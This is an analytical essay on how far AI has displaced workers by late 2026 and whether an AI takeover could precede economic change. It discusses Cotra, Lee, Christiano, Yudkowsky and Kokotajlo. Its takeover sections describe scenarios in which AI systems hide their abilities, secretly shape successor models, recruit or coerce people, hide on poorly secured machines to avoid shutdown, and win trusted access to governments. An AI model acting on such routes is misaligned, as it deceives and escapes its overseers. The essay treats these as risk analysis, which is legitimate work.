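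Job postings make it slightly easier to separate the effects of AI from those of the general economy. Irwin and Brown report that in industries with widespread AI use, the share of postings for entry-level jobs was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year ending June 2026. The share hardly changed across the broader economy. If a fifth of an industry's postings had been for entry-level jobs, a drop of this size would reduce that share to between 18.4% and 19.4%. Higher interest rates alone wouldn't obviously produce this pattern, because they should discourage companies from hiring senior staff too. But companies often cut junior hiring first when business is bad, and some of the industries that use AI most had also hired heavily during the pandemic.

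The effect on new graduates looks larger. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper that the US Census Bureau published in September, compares graduates by how exposed their college majors were to AI. For those with the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%. Part of the drop in earnings came from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors. This kind of displacement barely affects the unemployment rate, because a programmer who ends up working in a shop still counts as employed.

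Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, compares the job market for some recent graduates, especially in computer science, to that of a major recession. The comparison fairly conveys how bad things are for them, but the damage is hard to attribute to AI. Technology companies had been cutting back for their own reasons, and computer science is the field most exposed both to AI and to those companies. Studies that compare majors can remove causes that affect all graduates equally, but they have more trouble separating the effect of AI from a slump in one industry.

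These findings make it fairly likely that AI has reduced hiring of young people in the occupations it affects most, but they offer little evidence that it has displaced workers on a large scale. Even if AI accounted for all 1.5 million missing jobs, it would have displaced about 4.5% of the white-collar jobs expected from the old trend, and displacing half of them would mean almost 17 million missing jobs.

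Some of the hiring slowdown might have preceded AI's ability to do the work. A manager who expects AI to handle junior analysts' work next year has a reason not to hire junior analysts this year. If many managers think this way, jobs could disappear before AI can do them, and some might come back if AI falls short of expectations.

### AI revenue against the wage bill

Another way to judge the scale of displacement is to compare AI companies' revenue with workers' pay. Suppose AI companies take in $100 billion a year and American workers earn $13 trillion in wages and salaries, both rough figures for 2026. AI revenue would be less than 1% of those wages.

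AI revenue is less than 1% of total wages, but AI could be doing a larger share of the work. It is usually cheaper than the person it might replace, so a dollar of AI revenue can replace several dollars of wages. The Remote Labor Index gives a rough idea of how many. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project and most other models up to $50, while the professionals' work was worth about $580 on average. If the AI always succeeded and spent its whole budget, each dollar would replace about $4 to $12 of human work. At that rate, $100 billion of AI revenue could replace $0.4 trillion to $1.2 trillion in wages, or roughly 3% to 9% of the total.

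The true figure is probably well below that, because much of the revenue comes from uses that don't replace a worker, such as chatbots that help employed people do their jobs, students' homework, and tasks that no one would have hired a person to do. A substantial share also comes from outside the United States, while the $13 trillion covers only American wages.

Failed attempts also cost money. If Fable 5 used its full $150 on every project and clients accepted 15.8% of the results, each accepted project would cost about $950, well above the professional's $580, before paying anyone to check the work. Actual spending is often below the limit, and a sensible buyer would give the AI only the kinds of project it does well. Still, an agent that costs little per attempt can be expensive once its failures are counted.

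The revenue comparison is most useful for ruling out very large effects. For $100 billion of AI services to have displaced half of American wages, each dollar would have to replace $65 of human pay on average. That may happen for some tasks, such as answering routine customer questions, where an AI's reply costs almost nothing, but it's very unlikely across the whole economy. The comparison is too imprecise to distinguish 1% displacement from 5%. It would become less informative if competition pushed AI prices down, because revenue could then stay flat while AI took over much more work.

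### Slow adoption or overstated tests

AI does well on tests of paid work but has displaced few people, and there are two possible explanations. Firms might be slow to adopt AI that could already do their employees' jobs, much as AT&T was slow to install dial telephones. Or the tests might overstate what AI can do in real jobs, and firms still need their staff. Labor capability has arrived only if slow adoption is the main explanation.

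One way to decide between them is to look at organizations that understand the technology, want to use it and face few regulations. If AI could do most knowledge work, it should already be doing whole jobs there.

Researchers at Epoch AI tried to automate their own work. Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham gave six leading models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would have, and had one attempt at each task without human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were roughly tied for best, but no model reliably met Epoch's standards. The best models did well at coding and data analysis, where the task was clearly defined. They were weaker at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results.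 Hong and Burnham concluded that current models "cannot yet replace workers, at least not at Epoch."

Eleven tasks at a single research organization are a small sample. Epoch also set the standards itself, and a customer might accept lower ones. New employees rarely do everything right on their first attempt either, and they get feedback before anyone decides whether they can do the job. But the result fits Brand and Burnham's concern about self-contained tests, because the models did worst at the kind of judgment that a clear brief makes unnecessary.

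In October 2026, Google DeepMind published *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report on its newest model. The report found that AI was automating some parts of AI research and development, but that people were still involved.

If the work at DeepMind still involves people, a likely reason is that the AI isn't yet good enough to do without them. Slow adoption can't easily explain it, because DeepMind builds the models, employs people who know how to use them and has rivals to beat. The usual delays from contracts, training and distrust of a supplier hardly apply.

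However, the finding may partly reflect caution rather than need, because a company may want people involved in important work no matter how good its AI is. The company also may not need as many people as before. An engineer who once wrote two changes to a program a day might now direct an AI to make ten, with a few sentences of instruction for each. The company could then do the same work with far fewer engineers, even if a person took part in every change. Continued human involvement is therefore compatible with substantial displacement, though it is some evidence that AI can't do the engineers' whole jobs.

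The same report found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. If AI had become able to replace most researchers, the research would probably have sped up, although a shortage of computing power for experiments could still have held it back.

DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a more enthusiastic account a few weeks later. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes an interview, published on November 29, in which he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The AI was assisting scientists, so people may still have been directing the work, which is consistent with the October report. But that report found no significant acceleration, which is harder to reconcile with a major contribution to progress, unless the effect grew quickly in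 the meantime or the two statements used different standards. The October report is probably the better evidence, since it is a detailed safety assessment and an executive has good reasons to make the company's progress sound impressive.

The evidence from these organizations suggests that tests overstating AI's abilities explain more of the gap than slow adoption does. AI is very good at many of the tasks that make up knowledge work, but in late 2026 it still can't do most knowledge jobs from beginning to end. Slow adoption matters too, mainly for individual tasks. Many companies presumably employ people to write code or prepare documents that an AI could produce equally well, and have not yet reorganized their work around it. For those tasks, displacement already lags capability, even though AI can't yet replace most knowledge workers.

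If AI can't yet do most jobs, we should expect low displacement in 2026 whether firms later take two years or thirty to adopt it. Stable employment today is therefore not strong evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption will take decades, nor does the decline in junior hiring prove that it will be rapid.

The AI weaknesses that keep people in their jobs may not last long. The top score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in about nine months, and Mantell and Stewart report similarly fast progress in the strategy video game *Slay the Spire*. Within six months, the best models went from struggling to finish the game to winning over 90% of attempts at its basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model still won only 20% of attempts, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players. Games have clear rules and a definite winner, so they are a poor guide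 to how soon AI will learn to choose a good research question. A better sign that AI could replace workers would be an organization like Epoch giving it whole jobs and finding that it no longer needed to check the results.

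## What a sudden takeover needs from an economy run by people

Gradual disempowerment can't get far until AI replaces people at work, and by late 2026 it has replaced few. A sudden takeover needs more than a capable AI. An AI that excelled at every task could still pose little threat if nobody had connected it to other systems, or if its data center would fail within months without human technicians.

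An AI needs at least three things to take over. The first is abilities such as planning, research and persuasion. The second is access to computers, money, weapons or people, so that it can use those abilities. The third is a continued supply of power, chips and repairs, without which it would stop running soon after it won.

Slow adoption limits an AI's access and supplies much more than its abilities. Developers can improve its abilities even while the rest of the economy isn't using it. Its access depends on who uses it and what they trust it with. Its supply of electricity and chips depends on the people who run power stations and chip factories, at least until machines can do their jobs.

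### Strength in numbers

The traditional takeover story features an AI far more intelligent than any person. In Bostrom's version it has "cognitive superpowers" that let it improve itself, out-plan its opponents and invent weapons no army could resist. Holden Karnofsky argues on his blog, Cold Takes, that even AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together.

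A developer with enough computers to train a human-level AI could use the same computers to run an enormous number of copies, because training a model takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky compares this to Windows, which cost Microsoft vastly more to develop than it costs anyone to run.

Karnofsky adapts his figures from a report by Cotra on how much computation such an AI might need. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ calculations and that each copy then needs 10¹⁴ calculations per second. The computation used for training would therefore be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, or to run 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would be more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Each copy might have the skills of a highly paid scientist or software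 engineer. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and look for ways to run more copies on the computers they had.

The number of copies depends heavily on how much computation training takes. If better methods let a developer train a human-level AI with 10²⁷ calculations, a thousand times fewer, the same arithmetic gives only about 300,000 copies. An AI that arrives early because of such methods could therefore start with far fewer copies than Karnofsky describes.

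It might make up for this with speed. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the leading company in September 2027 runs 300,000 copies of its best model at about 50 times the speed of human thought, roughly equivalent to 15 million people working without a break. No research organization employs anywhere near that many people, but it is a tiny fraction of the world's population, so these AIs would have to win more through the quality of their work than through numbers.

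Karnofsky also assumes that the developer can afford to run all these copies. Readers of the post objected that a company might spend 99% of its budget on training and have little left to run them. One reply was that investors would probably invest the same amount again once the model had proved useful, and that computation keeps getting cheaper. This seems reasonable, but investors would expect the copies to do profitable work, and most copies would spend their time on tasks people gave them.

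A further assumption is that the AIs cooperate with each other against people. Copies of one model might well share its goals, but models from rival companies might not. One reader suggested that even a small difference in goals could make powerful AIs compete, which could give people time to react. Karnofsky thinks that having many companies with their own AIs offers little protection if the AIs would rather side with each other. It is hard to say in advance whether they would, though companies that train their models in similar ways may end up with similar results.

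### From capability to power

Karnofsky's AIs would start out on computers that other people own and could switch off. He admits that this would make a takeover harder but thinks a large enough population of AIs would find a way around it. Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual argument goes wrong at this step, from being capable to being powerful.

A diagram in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay shows where they disagree with people who worry about superintelligence. As dkalish explains in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, those people assume a more capable model is more or less automatically more powerful, so they concentrate on how to avoid losing control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't take that for granted. They use "power" to mean the ability to change things in the world, which takes permissions, money and equipment as well as intelligence. A model that can only answer questions in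 a chat window has very little power, even if its answers are superb.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* concludes that the risks of AI arise when people deploy it, and that developing it does little harm in itself. It argues that many of the limits on AI's power, like those on its adoption, lie outside the AI system. It also argues that people can control AI without first giving it the right goals, and that this doesn't look especially hard. In eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, Andrea Castagna, a policy researcher in Brussels, similarly says that military and government structures have evolved over decades and that nobody can simply drop a superintelligent computer into them.

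This is a good objection to the idea that capability alone is enough, but it is weaker if AIs could gain access that nobody meant to give them. Karnofsky suggests that AIs might recruit people through honest offers, deceit or threats, and that these people could own property and rent computers for them. The authorities would see only a business with human owners. AIs might also exploit a company's weak security to hide their activity on its machines. In either case, the AIs would aim to get somewhere safe from being switched off and build up resources from there.

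None of this requires much adoption of AI, and Karnofsky thinks very limited use could be more dangerous in some ways. If people ran only a few human-level AIs, there would be plenty of computing power that could run more. The researcher Carl Shulman compares this situation to dry tinder waiting for a spark. A single AI that escaped could copy itself many times and would face little competition from other AIs for money or computers. This would be a lot for one AI to do, though. It would have to escape, find helpers and grow a large operation without anyone realizing that these activities were connected, in a world where AI was rare enough to attract attention.

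The 2026 essay *ai is not normal technology* gives a different reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. It concedes that intelligence isn't enough for power, since the most powerful people are rarely the cleverest, but argues that powerful people hire clever ones and an AI could hire people and other AIs. It also points out that people are already giving AI access to important decisions. The US armed forces use it widely, and the Pentagon asked for unrestricted access to Anthropic's most advanced model for all lawful purposes.

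Using AI in an army doesn't put the AI in command, and much military work is routine office work. Still, the example shows why Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power may offer limited protection. Even if they are right that the two are different and that people should keep them apart, generals and executives may still give capable AI systems power because they want the benefits.

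### The users who matter most

Job statistics count every user equally, but an AI's access to power depends on a few of them. Suppose AI kept the books for ten million shops. Each copy could see only one shop's accounts, and if some copies misbehaved, the owners could go back to human bookkeepers. An AI that writes the code at a leading AI company, guards its network and helps train the next model has far more influence over what happens afterwards, even though it might replace only a few thousand people.

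A misaligned AI with influence in AI companies, the armed forces and senior levels of government wouldn't need to have spread to hospitals, schools or building sites for a sudden takeover. AI companies have the things it would most want, including large data centers and control over how future models turn out. Armed forces have weapons, and can defend a data center or shut one down by force. Senior officials can decide whether anyone investigates a suspicious model.

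*AI 2027* follows this route. A fictional company called OpenBrain lets its model Agent-4 handle the company's cybersecurity, because the model is better at hacking than any person and OpenBrain is afraid of Chinese spies. Agent-4 also does most of the research on its successor, Agent-5. Agent-4 is misaligned and secretly designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's goals instead of the company's. At one stage, only about 250 people know what OpenBrain's best AI can do, including 50 government officials.

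In Kokotajlo and Alexander's *AI 2027*, Agent-4 does not try to escape from the data center. They explain in a footnote that someone would eventually notice an escape, and that this drawback would probably outweigh the benefits. By staying and doing good work, Agent-4 can expect people to give it more responsibility. It relies on access that people grant deliberately, whereas Karnofsky pictures AIs setting up somewhere safe of their own.

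It also requires less ability from the AI. AI 2027 says that its story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Agent-5 gives useful advice, people come to rely on it, and fear of China leads them to give it more power.

The drawback for the AI is that its plan depends on people continuing to trust it. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that Agent-4 is working against them, but a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it. Two changed votes would have stopped Agent-4, at least for a while. AI 2027 has a second ending that branches off at this decision, in which people remain in control.

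In this scenario, bureaucracy and procurement rules slow even the Defense Department when it starts to use OpenBrain's AI in late 2026. A year later, cabinet officials and military leaders are talking to Agent-5 directly. They can do this before their departments reorganize, just as a doctor can use a chatbot before the hospital reorganizes.

### How much work AI does when control is lost

*AI 2027* describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. It doesn't give a figure for how much of the economy AI has automated by then. The nearest figure is in another of Kokotajlo and Alexander's footnotes, which has AI doing 25% of 2024's remote-work jobs by October 2027. If a third of all jobs could be done remotely, that would be about 8% of all jobs. Unemployment in the scenario has risen by 1% in a year and is still well within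 its historic range.

Most people therefore still have jobs when humans lose control. OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public only in mid-2028, when it begins to transform the economy. By the end of that year, factories in special economic zones are making a million robots a month. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* dates the automation of most of the economy to around 2029. The AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030, about two and a half years after the point of no return.

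The dates in AI 2027 are guesses, and AI 2027 says that AI progress through 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in its story. The order of events is more informative, because it shows how an AI could escape human control long before mass job displacement, without fighting anyone. In December 2027, the story's AI, Agent-5, could perhaps have attempted an open coup, but people could probably still have switched it off. It prefers to strengthen its position by giving advice and doing favors.

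The delay before the killing is just as important, because if everyone had died in January 2028, nobody would have been left to build the robots. During 2028 Agent-5 still depends on human workers. Displaced employees move to the new industrial zones for high pay, and the AI uses their phones and augmented-reality glasses to instruct them in every detail of building factories.

### AI that can survive without people

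Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for an AI population that could go on making more copies of itself indefinitely even if every person on Earth suddenly died. The population includes the chips the AIs run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that maintain that industry.

The AIs would first have to keep the power on and repair power plants, cables and data centers. Cotra suggests they could increase their numbers for a while by making their software more efficient. Eventually they would need more hardware. Robots would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centers and the power stations to run them. Later, the AIs might have to find substitutes for materials that ran out and cope with pollution from their own factories.

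AI might know exactly how to operate a power plant and still be unable to keep one running, because people had always done the physical work and nobody had built the robots to do it. Self-sufficiency therefore requires adoption as well as ability. The adoption can be limited to AI companies and their suppliers, where Cotra expects it to be quick.

At the start of 2026, Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. She expects a confusing transition in which AIs do most of the research and many robots are at work, but a few people still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain and nobody knows how replaceable they are.

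She connects this directly to extinction, since AIs that killed the last person before they could look after themselves would soon die too. But she thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while still relying on people for important physical work.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

A later post on Planned Obsolescence divides the path to independence into stages. For each stage, Cotra asks what would happen to a sector's output if all the people were taken out of it. In farming today, output would fall to zero and everybody would starve. Tractors and combine harvesters make farmers hugely more productive, but they need people to operate them.

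AI reaches adequacy in a sector when the sector could still produce something without people, even if the machines were slow and wasteful. It reaches parity when losing the AI would do more damage than losing the people, though losing the people would still hurt because they would be better at some of the work. It reaches supremacy when output would rise if the people left. Chess is already like this, since a person who teams up with a computer either plays the computer's moves or makes worse ones.

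Cotra applies these stages to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI. She doesn't think AI has reached adequacy in research. If AI agents replaced every human researcher today, she thinks they would probably get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she wouldn't be totally shocked to learn that AI had already reached adequacy, and she expects it to within a couple of years. Parity might take another couple of years, and supremacy one more year after that.

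Production involves far more physical work. Cotra expects the AIs that come out of automated research to need much less data than current ones to learn new skills, including how to operate robots, mines and chip factories. The main task would then be to install the AI in enough places and build enough machines for it to operate. By the time AI reached supremacy in production, every country would depend on a fully automated military, and taking over the world would be trivial.

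An AI's reasons for keeping people alive would change from stage to stage. Before adequacy in production, it can't survive without them. Just after adequacy it could, but it would produce much less. If losing all human workers would cut the output of chips and power by 90%, an AI that wanted to grow would have good reason to keep them. By supremacy that reason is gone, and the AI would have reason to keep people alive only if it cared about them for some other reason.

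### Cotra and Lee on how long independence would take

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about how soon AI will be self-sufficient. Cotra repeats her forecast that self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, who has reported on self-driving cars and delivery robots, puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

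Lee's main reason is that machines in the physical world keep taking longer than expected. Six years before the debate, he visited a university campus where a company called Starship delivered lunches with sidewalk robots. The robots were boxes on wheels that traveled at four miles an hour. They worked, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that they needed too much maintenance and human help for such a low-margin business.

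Cotra points out that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots. They aren't very useful yet, and she thinks this is mostly because their AI isn't good enough. If that's right, a big improvement in AI could make many existing robots useful at once.

Lee thinks robots' bodies are also a serious problem, especially their hands. A human hand has a huge number of touch sensors and can make very precise movements. Dancing looks impressive but is fairly easy for robots, which have trouble picking something up without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentions the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers may not have sensors that can record what a human hand feels, and so couldn't collect the data to train a robot to imitate it. Others reply that robots could use different sensors, as self-driving cars use lasers and radar to make up for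 cameras that are worse than human eyes.

Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots could do most tasks even with poor hands, perhaps after people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. He considers durability more important. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts.

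Frequent repairs would be a problem for an AI trying to do without people. If it had a million robots that each broke down once a week, and a technician could fix twenty a week, it would need 50,000 technicians. Robots could take over the repairs only if their hands were good enough.

It also takes time to build up the number of robots. Cotra asks whether it would be right to extend the trend if everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee agrees that growth becomes fairly predictable once it has started, apart from the problem of repairs. If production started at 10,000 robots a year and doubled annually, the total built would pass a million in the seventh year and 100 million in the fourteenth. Lee expects it to take ten to twenty years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots, so the disagreement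 is largely about how many robots AI would need and when the doubling begins.

They also disagree about tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have but nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists in Taiwan know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

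Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge already, because automating chip production would be very profitable when demand for chips exceeds supply. She adds that future AI may be so good at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee isn't sure that automation would make the factories much more profitable, since most routine work there is probably automatic already and the remaining staff are there to deal with problems.

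Trial and error would suit some parts of the supply chain better than others. An AI with a large stock of spare chips might have years to learn how to make new ones, but it would have much less time to learn how to repair a power grid that had just failed.

Lee's evidence comes from products that had to make a profit. A delivery robot that needs constant attention may be a bad business, but an AI that had already taken control might accept expensive robots that kept breaking. Thin margins are therefore a better reason to doubt that companies will build such robots before a takeover than to doubt that an AI could build them afterward.

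AI may also be able to do without robots. Cotra can imagine superintelligent AI directing laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, and she finds it hard to say this is very unlikely. Lee accepts that a lot of very smart AIs would probably figure something out but thinks the technology could take decades. If it came early, AI could become self-sufficient even if the economy had hardly adopted it, because a few laboratories would be enough to get started.

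### Thousands of people or tens of millions

The number of people AI still needs may matter more for a takeover than the date when it needs none. Cotra guesses that sustaining the current AI population takes tens of millions of people, and she wants researchers to map the supply chain and track how that number falls. Once the number reached thousands or hundreds, a small group who had willingly changed sides, or whom AI had coerced, could be enough to keep the AI running.

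She asks Lee to consider a thousand unskilled people wearing head cameras and earpieces, with AI telling them what to do. Millions of robots would do everything else. The people would need no training in chipmaking, because the AI would supply all the knowledge.

Lee agrees that AI could run a society by directing people through earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace people completely, although he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. But he thinks it would take far more than a thousand people, probably tens of millions. Robots might do 99% of many tasks and still need people on site for the rest, all over the world. If AI needs a resource from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be there. Other people have to climb telephone poles, crawl under buildings to connect cables and cut down trees.

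The point about geography is convincing for an economy that works much as it does now, but an AI in control could simplify the economy by closing most mines, keeping a few well-stocked sites and giving up on most of the products that people want. It would then need fewer workers, though probably many more than a thousand at first. A few thousand workers could live at a handful of guarded sites, whereas tens of millions would require something close to a government, with food, transport and some way to keep order across many countries.

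### Takeovers that could happen while people still work

An AI whose goal requires it to survive can't kill everyone until it is self-sufficient, or has stored enough to last until it is. While AI needs human technicians and miners, this protects people from the most frightening kind of takeover, though not completely. An AI might overestimate how well it could manage alone, or have a goal that doesn't require it to survive.

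An AI that rules over people doesn't need to be self-sufficient, because people can keep the economy running. It could gain control of an AI company and then of a government through advice and trusted access, while everyone else went on working for their usual wages. Most workers at a power station, for example, would not know that their work was helping a misaligned AI stay in control. This kind of takeover needs little AI adoption outside a few institutions, so it could happen during the window, before AI has displaced most workers.

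AI could also take power openly and make people work for it by threatening them or by controlling the money and goods they depend on. This is harder because the AI would need enough weapons or other leverage to control a large workforce, and it would be vulnerable to sabotage and strikes, although workers might not be able to exploit that vulnerability. It could still happen during the window if the AI had strong support in a military, or human allies who ran things on its behalf.

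Extinction during the window is less likely but possible. If AI depends on, say, 50 million people, that is only about 1% of the world's working-age population, so AI companies and their suppliers could in theory replace all of them while nearly everyone else still had a job. Lee's examples count against this, since mines and power lines serve the whole economy and are hard to automate for one industry alone. Extinction this early would require an AI supply chain that automated its physical work many years before everyone else, or a substitute for robots that nobody has invented yet. Otherwise, an AI that took over during the window would have to keep people alive and working until it had built the machines to replace them.

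## Arguments over whether takeover or economic change comes first

A misaligned AI might be able to take over while people still did most of the work, but weaker AI could transform the economy before any such AI existed. In that case, the window for sudden takeover would be short or would never open. AI safety researchers have argued since at least 2018 about whether takeover or economic change would come first, usually by forecasting world output.

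AI could double economic output without displacing any workers if it did work that nobody did before. But it could hardly speed up the whole world economy unless people used it very widely, so a forecast of rapid growth implies wide adoption.

### Christiano's case for growth first

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case that the economy will change first. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Researchers use "takeoff" to mean AI's rise from modest to overwhelming influence. Christiano calls this version slow, but it is slow only compared with more sudden ones. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, while at the recent rate of around 3%, doubling takes about 23 years.

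Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so before anyone has an AI that could take over the world, someone will have built and used one that is nearly as good. Suppose a company could raise enough money to train an AI capable of seizing control. Six months earlier, a rival could have raised half as much, trained an AI that could transform the economy but not seize control, and collected the profits. The more dangerous AI would then arrive in a world that already had a lot of powerful AI, and where people knew this.

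A comment on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, evidently by Christiano, gives a simple model of the growth this would produce. Suppose AI can substitute perfectly for people, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 100, the figures look like this:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth since the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
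| 1 | 1.2 | 101.2 | – |
| 2 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 3 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 4 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 6 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the four years between year 1 and year 5, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling. Total output then doubles again in a single year. A yearly tripling of AI output is therefore roughly the boundary between slow and fast takeoff. If AI output grew tenfold each year, the one-year doubling would come before a four-year doubling was complete.

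The model also shows that the warning might come late. Growth still looks ordinary in year 2, only three years before the one-year doubling begins. In year 3, when growth has reached an alarming 7%, AI produces about a tenth of total output.

The commenter expects reality to be slower than this, because people and AI can produce more together than separately, and because new computers and factories take time to build. But while few people work on AI research, a large share of AI labor might go into it. AI progress could then speed up noticeably once AI did the work of millions of people, long before it did the work of billions. The commenter raised their estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%, mostly in scenarios close to the boundary.

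### Yudkowsky's case for growth staying on trend

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of an AI takeover, expected no such period of rapid growth. In an online exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he predicted that the world economy would keep growing at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone.

Yudkowsky's main reason is that something other than technology often holds the economy back. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and testing, approval and manufacturing took the rest of the time. An AI that designed one in an hour would save less than a day. Perfect machine translation would leave most barriers to trade and migration in place, since few involve language. An AI that built houses would need the same permits as a human builder. If governments badly wanted to double output, they could allow more immigration and house building now.

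These barriers would hold until some AI could get around them, and Yudkowsky thinks such an AI could also take over. Scott Alexander's summary of the dispute, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, reports Yudkowsky's prediction that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car, since the car needs government approval and a takeover doesn't.

Regulation explains slow change in medicine and housing better than in software, where a company can usually let AI write its code without regulatory approval. But Yudkowsky's prediction could still be right even if some industries grow quickly. If rules and habits kept half of the world economy at its present size, the other half would have to grow by 38% in a year for the total to grow by 19%.

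Misaligned AI might also slow growth by hiding its abilities. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ doubles every six months. It is now at 200 and expects to need 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. If people would switch it off after learning how close it was, its best plan is to pretend to be less capable for a year. Its owners would get less useful work out of it that year, so the economy would grow more slowly than the AI's real abilities allowed.

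Yudkowsky also argues that a slightly worse AI could have a far smaller effect. He compares AI to a nuclear reactor, where each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones, the number falls to about 1/22,000 of its starting level after 10,000 generations. With 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold. Recursive self-improvement might have a similar threshold, so that AI just below it would contribute little and AI just above it would set off runaway improvement. He also notes that chimpanzees share most of their brain design with humans but have far less than 10% of our effect on the world.

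Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could bring out abilities that evolution had not selected for. AI companies, by contrast, are trying to make their products useful and would quickly make any small change that helped. Current AI takes a long time to deploy, and Christiano expects very powerful AI to take little time and the AI in between to take an intermediate time.

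Christiano seems more convincing about the usefulness of weaker AI, because it is easier to picture an AI that helps with research improving gradually than better technology achieving nothing for a long time. Alexander also doubts the reactor comparison, since nothing in AI research obviously corresponds to neutrons dying out. But useful AI raises world output only after people adopt it, and Yudkowsky's objection is harder to answer on this point, because even very valuable weaker AI could have too little time to spread.

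### Kokotajlo on capabilities and delays

Kokotajlo had already argued in 2020 that world output was a poor guide to when people would lose control. The argument depends only on when AI gains the capabilities to drive economic growth and the capabilities to bring about a point of no return, and on how long each set takes to have its effect. It doesn't require a sudden jump in AI's abilities or growth that stays on trend until the end.

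Suppose AI becomes able to speed up growth in year G, and growth responds g years later. AI becomes able to cause a point of no return in year P, and the point of no return follows p years later. It comes before the growth if

P + p < G + g, or equivalently P − G < g − p.

If the economy takes eight years to respond and a takeover takes one, the takeover comes first even if takeover capabilities arrive almost seven years after the economic ones. Some writers hold that an AI able to do most jobs could thereby take over. If so, takeover capabilities arrive no later than economic ones, and a takeover comes first whenever it takes less time than the economy's response.

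Kokotajlo argues that anyone who expects a takeover and economic change to arrive together has to show both that the capabilities are closely related and that the delays are similar. This is fair, but it only shows that the two could happen far apart. To show that a takeover is likely to come first, Kokotajlo gives three reasons why it might be quicker.

One reason takeover could come before economic change is that it may take different skills. Politics and war could be easier for AI to learn than everything needed to accelerate the world economy. AI researchers have often been wrong about which skills would be hard for AI, so the idea that it will learn economic skills first deserves little confidence.

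Cost could also lead to a takeover before widespread economic change. New AI capabilities tend to start out expensive and get cheaper. To replace millions of workers, an AI has to cost less than they do. But a single AI that advised a political faction could be worth having at a million dollars a day, or $365 million a year, which a government or a large company could afford. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, human-level AI costs $10,000 per hour of thinking, which makes it too expensive to replace office workers, but it is clever enough to get past the people who might have stopped it.

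Faster economic growth also involves more building than a takeover. Companies have to design and test new products and robots, build factories and chip plants, and compete with established firms that have already paid for theirs. A takeover could use existing armies and institutions. Kokotajlo points out that Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, less time than many superior products take to win a market.

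Kokotajlo suggests that a misaligned AI could win without conquering anything, by neutralizing its opposition, because its position would then improve with time. If a faulty safety method had produced the AI, it would only have to help persuade powerful people that the method had worked and that the method's critics were paranoid. Many respected people would probably be saying so already. In 2020 Kokotajlo described the opposition as a tiny group of researchers and bloggers. It is much larger now, and governments have commissioned reports on loss of control, so this route has probably become harder.

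One objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can cause a catastrophe, so growth should accelerate somewhat before any catastrophe. Kokotajlo answers that growth would speed up only after AI had automated an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%, and that by then it might well have automated enough to make at least one point of no return possible.

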